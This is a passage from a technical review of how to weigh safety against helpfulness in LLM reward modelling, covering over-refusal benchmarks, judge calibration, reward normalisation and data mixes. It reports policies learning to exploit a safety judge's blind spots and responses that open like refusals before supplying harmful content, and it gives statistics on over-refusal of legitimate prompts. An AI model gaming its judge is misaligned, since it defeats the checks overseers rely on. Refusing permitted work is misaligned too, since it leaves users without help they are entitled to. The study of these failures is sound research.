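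A policy can get a perfect result on StrongREJECT by refusing everything, or on XSTest by answering everything, so results from one kind of test mean little without the other. The judge also needs different instructions for each. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, counts a refusal as correct on most of its tests but as an error on XSTest.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, provide a good example of why more than one over-refusal test is useful. They trained policies with a switched reward. On harmful prompts, a commercial safety judge called Jev scored how likely the response was to be harmless. On other prompts, it scored how likely the response was not to be a refusal. In one version, GPT-4o mini decided the cases in which Jev was unsure about harm. Each trained policy has two results because the researchers ran the training twice:

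| Policy | HarmBench: attacks that succeed | StrongREJECT: harm score | XSTest: safe prompts refused | OR-Bench: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before training | 28.7% | 0.018 | 8.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1, Jev and GPT-4o mini | 2.3%, 9.7% | 0.006, 0.015 | 8.0%, 5.2% | 49.7%, 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 24.0% | 0.051 | 8.4% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5, Jev only | 5.3%, 4.7% | 0.007, 0.001 | 10.0%, 20.8% | 47.8%, 76.9% |

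OR-Bench shows that the Llama policy refused far more borderline prompts after training, even though the training rewarded it for answering such prompts and included examples from the wider OR-Bench collection. XSTest did not reveal this problem. On that test alone, the policy appears to have become much safer without refusing more safe prompts. StrongREJECT could hardly register an improvement in safety because Llama's score started so close to zero, while HarmBench showed a large one.

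XSTest has been public since 2023, and a high score on it may no longer mean much. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new test questions, found a weak negative correlation between models' XSTest results and their results on its own over-refusal test. In its tests, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities, so an overall over-refusal rate can hide a problem category, just as an overall safety score can.

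Studies disagree about whether safer models refuse more legitimate requests. In *SSP-Bench*, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal was 0.84. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found almost no correlation (−0.10) between rates of violation and over-refusal. It paired its harmful instructions with benign ones, which most models readily carried out. *SSP-Bench* used questions near the boundary between harmful and harmless, and the trade-off may appear only for such questions.

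A single refusal rate doesn't solve the problem either. *RefusalBench* (2026) sorts biology research prompts into tiers and scores models with Youden's J, which here is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of legitimate prompts refused. A model that refuses 80% of harmful prompts and 10% of legitimate ones gets 0.7, and one that refuses 90% of both gets zero. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but had a J close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher J. However, J treats both kinds of error as equally bad, as OpenAI's F1 score does.

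### Does an accurate reward model produce a better policy?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the resulting responses depends on how the developer uses the model. Malik and colleagues first tried best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. The seven tasks covered mathematics, coding, facts and similar skills, but none tested safety.

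The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 over nine tasks. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 38.0 |
| Same family, mediocre | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Same family, good | 68.7 | 59.8 |
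| Different starting model, best score of all | 72.9 | 54.5 |

A very bad reward model ruined the policy, but above a score of about 50, further accuracy made no difference. The most accurate reward model barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy starting from different models. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

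Other studies also find weak links between benchmark scores and policy performance. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning. It found a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy on one benchmark and the policy's results, and a stronger one when the score also reflected whether the reasoning was sound.

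One explanation is that accuracy counts every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some ranking errors do no damage in training and a few even help. For instance, misranking two responses the policy never writes does no harm, while favoring a stock refusal that it writes often could affect thousands of updates. The paper's alternative measures weight errors by the damage they do. These usually predicted the policy's performance better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

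The most direct evidence on safety comes from *CleanRM* (2026), which corrects mislabelled preference data before training the reward model. Policies trained with the corrected reward models were safer than those trained on the uncorrected labels, and on one test a Qwen3 policy's safety score rose by 79.5%. But all three policy tests measured harm, so some of the gain could have come from refusing more. Developers choosing prompt-conditioned weights most need to know whether accuracy on "should respond" pairs predicts how often the policy refuses borderline prompts, and none of these studies tests that.

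### What the tests miss

**Long conversations.** The safety items in these reward model tests each have one prompt and one reply, so they could not have detected the lasting evasiveness of Anthropic's early assistant.

Each safety pair in RewardBench and RM-Bench contains a refusal and an answer, so a reward model can do well by recognising the refusal and guessing the type of prompt, without judging how safe the answer is. Liu and colleagues found that Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model clearly separated right from wrong responses only on safety, where the two look least alike.

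Tests of the policy have a similar weakness. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it opens like one, whatever comes next. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with an open safety classifier, WildGuard, the policy produced more responses that WildGuard passed with confidence but one judge found harmful. Most of these began with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. A response can also sound helpful but withhold the answer, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tells its human labellers to count that as a refusal.

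**Judges with the same biases.** If a policy exploits its reward model's mistakes, a similar judge may make the same mistakes in the final test. In a set of 267 harmful responses, Jev confidently passed 30 as safe. Llama Guard 3, another classifier, also missed 15 of those 30. It would have missed about three if the two classifiers' errors were independent.

Lee and colleagues also tried rounding Jev's probability to 0 or 1 before using it as the reward. The success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. But among responses to harmful prompts, the share that Jev confidently passed and a separate judge rated harmful rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other.

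Human review is a necessary but imperfect check. In a sample from other runs, human annotators flagged ten responses as harmful that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. But the two human annotators often disagreed, and none of the ten had a harmful label from both.

**Graded answers to dual-use prompts.** Finer scales exist for harmful requests. The grader in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 1 to a refusal or a safe alternative, 3 to vague or incomplete help, and 5 to complete instructions. This scale would put the usable guide to car theft at the bad end, but it can't rank a good overview above a refusal. *RefusalBench* varies the risk of the request instead, but its headline measure counts only refusals. A useful test would include an overview, a refusal and a guide for each dual-use prompt, and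 report the three pairwise comparisons separately.

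## Setting weights and thresholds across categories of prompt

Any method that changes the weight by prompt relies on a judgement about the prompt, and some of those judgements will be wrong. The number of mistakes depends on the classifier and on how rare harmful prompts are. Suppose 2% of prompts are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 3% of the rest. Out of 10,000 prompts:

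| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not harmful | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Share that is harmful | 39% | 0.1% | 2% |

The classifier labels 97% of all prompts correctly, but only 39% of the prompts it flags are harmful. If the reward simply switched between two scores based on its flags, most of the prompts for which caution was rewarded would be legitimate requests.

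### How likely does harm have to be?

Whether 39% is enough to put safety first depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a prompt is harmful, given everything the developer knows about it. Let C_harm be the cost of complying with a harmful prompt and C_refuse the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Putting safety first has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_refuse, and putting helpfulness first has an expected cost of pC_harm. Safety should take priority when

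$$p\,C_{\text{harm}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{refuse}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > p^* = \frac{C_{\text{refuse}}}{C_{\text{refuse}}+C_{\text{harm}}}$$

Each needless refusal carries a penalty of 1 in the table. The last three columns show the total penalty over the 10,000 prompts if every wrong label leads to a wrong response, with the lowest in bold.

| Cost of harm | Threshold p* | Ignore the flags | Follow the flags | Put safety first everywhere |
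|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | **200** | 304 | 9,800 |
| 2 | 33% | 400 | **314** | 9,800 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 4,000 | **494** | 9,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 200,000 | 10,294 | **9,800** |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer does better without the classifier, because 39% is below the 50% threshold. If harm is 1,000 times worse, even the unflagged prompts are slightly too risky to answer. Since a useful chatbot can't refuse every prompt, the developer then needs a better classifier or a reward that still depends on safety for unflagged prompts, as Chen and colleagues' minimum rule does.

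The most dangerous requests are usually also the rarest. If one prompt in 5,000 is harmful and the classifier has the same error rates, only 0.6% of flagged prompts are harmful. That is still six times the threshold for a cost of 1,000, so safety should take priority on flagged prompts. Unflagged prompts are now harmless enough to answer.

Caution harms legitimate users less when the model can give a good partial answer. Suppose a broad overview does no harm, and a legitimate user loses 0.3 by getting it instead of a full answer, compared with 1 for a refusal. With harm weighted at 20, the overview is better than the full answer once p is above 0.3/20.3, or 1.5%, whereas a refusal is better than the full answer only once p is above 4.8%. A developer whose model can write useful overviews can therefore be careful with more prompts.

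### Why categories need different thresholds

A developer might choose a ratio of 2 for cruel jokes about a colleague, 20 for getting into someone else's account, and 1,000 for help with a weapon that could kill many people. A single threshold would be far too strict for the jokes or far too lax for the weapon request.

The harm from refusing also varies. Someone who can't get help with a Python process will look it up elsewhere, but someone who is refused an answer about whether two medicines are safe together may take them anyway.

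These ratios are value judgements. An experiment can measure how often a policy refuses questions about medicines, but it can't determine how many such refusals are as bad as one piece of dangerous advice. Choosing a metric implies a ratio even if none is stated. Youden's J, for example, gives equal weight to the *rates* of the two errors, so when 2% of prompts are harmful, maximising J amounts to treating one harmful answer as 49 times as bad as one needless refusal.

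The ratio also translates directly into a weight. Suppose the safety score S were the probability that a response does no harm, and the helpfulness score H the probability that it meets a legitimate need. A full answer would then have S = H = 1 − p, and a refusal would have S = 1 and H = 0. With a safety weight of w, the refusal wins when w > 1 − p, so the weight that puts the threshold in the right place is

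$$w = 1-p^* = \frac{C_{\text{harm}}}{C_{\text{harm}}+C_{\text{refuse}}}$$

That gives 0.667 for a ratio of 2, 0.952 for 20 and 0.999 for 1,000. With scores this good, the weight would need to change only between categories with different costs, and the scores would reflect the differences between prompts within a category.

### Putting two scores on one scale

Scores from reward models trained on pairs are not probabilities of this kind. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, and the spread of the scores is largely a by-product of training. If helpfulness scores vary three times as much as safety scores, a nominal safety weight of 0.8 gives safety an influence of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and helpfulness an influence of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so safety has only 57% of the total.

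Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt. They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of that. The policy then trains on the sum of the logarithms:

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(S(x,y)-S_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)+\log\sigma\big(H(x,y)-H_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

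Subtracting the reference score cancels any constant specific to the prompt. If the two judgements of a given response are independent, u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on both counts. This probability resembles OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety, but with probabilities instead of grades.

One of the paper's examples compares two responses. The first beats each of two references with probability 0.9. The second beats one with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.45. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the transformed reward is higher for the first because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while 0.99 × 0.45 ≈ 0.45.

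The transformation also limits how far helpfulness can make up for harm. Here are two replies to the wifi request, with made-up scores relative to the references:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Raw sum | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | −4 | +4 | **0** | −4.04 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | −3 | **−3.74** |

The compliant reply's transformed reward can't rise above −4.02, however useful the reply becomes, so it never overtakes the refusal's. With raw scores, the compliant reply is already ahead, and its lead could grow.

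The choice of reference for each aim acts as a weight. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. When they trained on both aims, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. A low reference is easy to exceed, so its term soon has little effect and training concentrates on the other aim.

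They compared the method with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The transformed reward more often produced responses that beat the starting model's median on both aims. It also led to fewer stock replies telling users to consult a professional, a problem in Anthropic's early assistant. Part of the benefit depends on a separate reference for each prompt. In a test on helpfulness alone, using one fixed reference for all prompts did worse than using the raw scores.

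This is good evidence for the transformation, but it shows little about refusals of harmful requests, because the researchers used only prompts from the helpfulness dataset when they trained on both aims. The method also inherits errors in the safety score. For example, if a harmlessness model scores a reference refusal 2 points above the answer about a Python process, the answer has only a 12% chance of counting as harmless.

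### What normalisation removes

The training algorithm can undo some of this work, or make it unnecessary. GRPO usually normalises rewards within each prompt's group of responses, while some other methods whiten them over a whole batch of prompts, as Meta did for Llama 2. The difference shows up with two prompts and two responses to each:

| Response | Reward | Normalised within the prompt | Whitened over the batch |
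|---|---|---|---|
| Wifi: compliance | 0.50 | −1 | −0.18 |
| Wifi: refusal | 0.58 | +1 | 0.14 |
| Sleep: empty reply | 0.20 | −1 | −1.38 |
| Sleep: useful answer | 0.90 | +1 | 1.42 |

GRPO normalizes rewards within each prompt, so gaps of 0.08 and 0.70 produce the same advantages. Multiplying both weights for the wifi request by 10 would change its rewards to 5.0 and 5.8 but leave its advantages at −1 and +1. The ratio of the weights still matters, because changing the safety weight from 0.8 to 0.3 ranks compliance first and reverses the signs of the advantages.

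Giving harmful prompts bigger rewards therefore won't make them count for more, at least with this version of GRPO. A developer who wants that effect can scale the advantages after normalisation or include more harmful prompts.

Batch-wide whitening keeps the relative sizes, so the sleep question has almost nine times the influence of the wifi request. It also keeps differences in average reward between types of prompt. If ordinary prompts get higher rewards than harmful ones, most responses to harmful prompts end up below zero, even good refusals. In PPO, the value model can learn to subtract these differences, though this may take time.

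Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a reward that scores safety on 1,000 harmful prompts and helpfulness on 1,000 harmless ones. They train with a version of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, to avoid a known bias in how GRPO treats easy and hard prompts. Without that division, the score with the larger range would have more influence on training, so they put both on a scale from 0 to 1, passing the helpfulness score through a sigmoid.

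The sigmoid puts all scores in the same range, but it can shrink equal gaps between raw scores by different amounts. If two replies to one prompt have raw scores of 1 and −1, the gap after the sigmoid is 0.46. If two replies to another prompt have raw scores of 5 and 3, the gap is 0.04, although the pairwise loss is the same in both cases. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt before applying the sigmoid would avoid this. The paper is about keeping models safe through later fine-tuning and doesn't test different ways of scaling.

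### The data mix as a hidden weight

If every prompt contributes a training signal of about the same size, the balance between safety and helpfulness depends on how many prompts of each type the developer includes. In Meta's experiment with Llama 2, adding safety data made false refusals more common, mainly on borderline prompts. This happened even though the reward weights did not change and safety examples never made up more than about a tenth of the data.

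In one example, the user asked the model to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is "an abomination", then invited her out for a slice. With half the safety data, the model accepted in character. With all the safety data, it declined and objected to the word "abomination". The safety score rose from 0.44 to 0.70, and the helpfulness score fell from 0.81 to 0.04.

The kind of safety data matters as well as the amount. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, divide it into three groups:

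| Group | What the prompt contains | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A risky subject, without bad intent | Safety keeps improving |
| Implicit | Bad intent, without an openly risky subject | Safety levels off after about 3,000 examples |
| Mixed | Both | A small amount (1,000) helps |

Their explanation is that a model can learn to recognise bad intent from a few thousand examples, while handling risky subjects requires knowledge it may lack. In their example, a model that doesn't know the difference between a common painkiller and an illegal drug with a similar name can be safe only by refusing to discuss either, and more training on refusals won't teach it the difference.

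Two models were trained on about 260,000 general examples plus varying amounts of safety data. The plain versions used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper's own version used 10,000 explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed examples.

| Model and safety data | BeaverTails: safe | Company's own test: safe | General ability |
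|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, plain DPO, 20,000 | 97.2% | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3, plain DPO, 60,000 | 99.3% | 77.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3, chosen mix, 14,000 | 98.2% | 90.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2, plain DPO, 20,000 | 95.3% | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2, plain DPO, 60,000 | 98.2% | 76.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2, chosen mix, 14,000 | 97.1% | 90.8% | 80.4% |

Tripling the safety data lowered both models' general ability scores by about 8 points. The chosen mix avoided that loss and did much better on 10,000 difficult prompts from a search app, though plain DPO with 60,000 examples was slightly safer on BeaverTails. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mix, because the 14,000-example models also used a modified form of DPO that concentrates on selected parts of the data. The general ability scores come from exams in subjects such as mathematics and coding, which would miss most needless refusals.

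Tan and colleagues recommend one explicit example for every 20 to 30 general examples, one implicit example for every 50 to 100, and one mixed example for every 100 to 200. Their own best mix had one mixed example for every 260 general examples, which is outside the range they recommend, so these ratios are a rough starting point for other models.

### A hidden weight that moves

The balance can shift after a developer has set the mix, as Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained a separate safety teacher, then merged it with a teacher trained for coding and reasoning. In the safety teacher's reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the data mix, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Harmless safety tasks therefore made up less than 1% of the mix.

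The reward is a pass or fail that depends on the request's label. On a harmless request, the policy passes by answering and fails by refusing or changing the subject. On a harmful request, those outcomes are reversed. The judge also receives context missing from the label, such as the earlier turns of a conversation or the original intention behind a disguised request. On harmful prompts, a bare refusal earns the same reward as a helpful redirection, and on dual-use prompts, a broad overview earns the same reward as a detailed guide.

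| Stage | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Merging the teachers | −4.4% | +9.9% |

These are relative changes. If each is measured from the previous stage, the two stages together raised harmful refusals by about 3.5% and lowered harmless compliance by about 1.6%. Reflection AI saw the same swing and recovery across its training iterations. A developer who measured over-refusal right after reinforcement learning and lowered the safety weight to fix it would probably have ended up with a less safe model than intended.

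The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests on the company's own test and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Model size also affects this balance. In earlier iterations, enlarging the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data reduced over-refusal by 48.7% and success on harmful requests by 3.1%. Settings tuned on a small model may be too cautious, or slightly too permissive, for a large one.

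A mix with so many harmful prompts also changes how reliable each label is, even though the classifier's error rates stay the same. If the classifier from the start of this section were run on five harmful prompts for every harmless one, more than 99% of the flagged prompts would be harmful. But so would about a fifth of the unflagged ones, and a switch would reward the policy for complying with them.

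### Checking a judge's probabilities

A threshold such as 4.8% is useful only if the probabilities it applies to are roughly right. Lee and colleagues checked this for Jev, the commercial judge that estimates how likely a response is to be harmful, by comparing its probabilities with human labels. They grouped responses with similar probabilities, found the gap in each group between the average probability and the share that people had labeled harmful, and averaged the gaps. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 0.014 (1.4 percentage points) for Jev, 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard.

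They also looked for a confidence cut-off above which they could use Jev's verdicts without consulting a stronger judge. Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. They chose 0.93, the lowest cut-off at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses. In a larger test, 19.4% of responses fell below the cut-off and would go to the stronger judge.

Jev's only confident errors were the 30 harmful responses that it passed. This is consistent with good calibration, because Jev confidently passes a response with a 5% probability of harm, and one in 20 such responses is harmful if the probability is accurate. Treating everything below 7% as safe makes sense when passing a harmful response is at most about 13 times as bad as a false alarm, so the same cut-off can't suit every category. Raising the confidence cut-off to 0.99 reduced the confident misses from 11.2%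 of harmful responses to 1.9%, but sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge.

Training against a judge with errors in one direction could push a policy towards exactly those errors. To find out, Lee and colleagues had a second judge, Qwen3Guard, score the responses during training without affecting the reward. These are the results for a Llama policy rewarded with Jev's probability:

| Responses to harmful prompts | First 50 steps | Steps 150 to 299 |
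|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Harmful and confidently passed by Jev | 1.48% | 0.54% |
| Share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed | 14.3% | 18.1% |

The middle row shows that the amount of harm Jev missed fell by almost two thirds. It fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, and the drop was statistically significant in seven of them. Harm that Jev could detect fell faster, which is why the last row alone suggests that the policy was learning to exploit Jev.

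Rounding the probability to 0 or 1 increased missed harm instead. With the rounded reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards and so provided no training signal, compared with 70% to 75% with the unrounded probability. Lee and colleagues also point to the larger spread of rewards in the remaining groups, but their training normalises rewards within each group, which should remove most of that difference.

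On medical and mental-health prompts, confidently missed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points in the two runs with rounded rewards. On all other prompts it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, which could be chance. The finding is tentative because a third judge found no significant change on health prompts, and the researchers split the data this way only after seeing the results. It is still a good reason to check calibration by category. Only about a tenth of the harmful training prompts concerned health, so an overall average would have hidden most of the increase on health prompts.

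The second judge also makes errors. Human annotators reviewed 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and only 13.3% were harmful according to the final labels. Automated estimates of missed harm are therefore better for tracking changes in it than for measuring how much there is.

Good calibration on harm was not enough to balance safety with helpfulness. On prompts that were not harmful, the basic reward only discouraged refusals, and the resulting Llama policies won 23% and 34% of comparisons with the original model on general instructions. Adding a helpfulness score raised those win rates to 59% and 53%. However, the policies trained with it refused 43% and 23% of OR-Bench's hard borderline prompts, compared with 26% and 16% without it. Usefulness on ordinary requests and willingness to answer alarming-looking ones therefore need separate checks.

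### A calibration procedure

The order of the steps matters because each one uses numbers from earlier steps. Requests about getting into accounts and networks, such as the one about a neighbour's wifi, can serve as an example category.

1. **Fix the costs.** Choose a ratio for each category before seeing any results, so that nobody picks the one that flatters a favourite model. A ratio of 20 gives this category a threshold of 4.8% and a starting safety weight of 0.95.

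2. **Label the prompts.** Have people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged prompts from real use, because a training set usually contains far more harmful prompts. The sample gives the probability of harm in each group. Where annotators disagree, keep the disagreement as a probability, much as Pragma-VL uses variation between ratings to adjust its weights.

3. **Match the scales.** Score several responses from the current policy to each prompt, subtract a reference score, and compare the spread of the two scores. Then find out what the training algorithm does to the rewards. If it normalises within each prompt, set the importance of the category through the number of prompts or a multiplier on the advantages.

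4. **Check each category.** Measure accuracy separately for each type of prompt within the category. A hundred labelled examples are too few to cover every category. Being 95% confident of more than 95% accuracy takes at least 59 examples each, or 1,121 for the 19 kinds of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF.

5. **Retrain.** Run each setting more than once and test several checkpoints. In one of the Llama runs that used GPT-4o mini's verdicts as the reward, the success rate of HarmBench attacks was 73% after 100 steps and 1.7% after 200. Change either the weights or the data mix between runs, since changing both makes it impossible to tell which one worked.

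6. **Recheck as the policy changes.** New responses can expose errors that the old ones did not, and later training stages can move the balance again. An updated judge needs a check too. When Jev's maker released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 responses for $0.14 and found that the two versions agreed on at least 98% of them. They kept the cut-off at 0.93. Selecting it afresh would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two responses, which is too little evidence for loosening a safety check.
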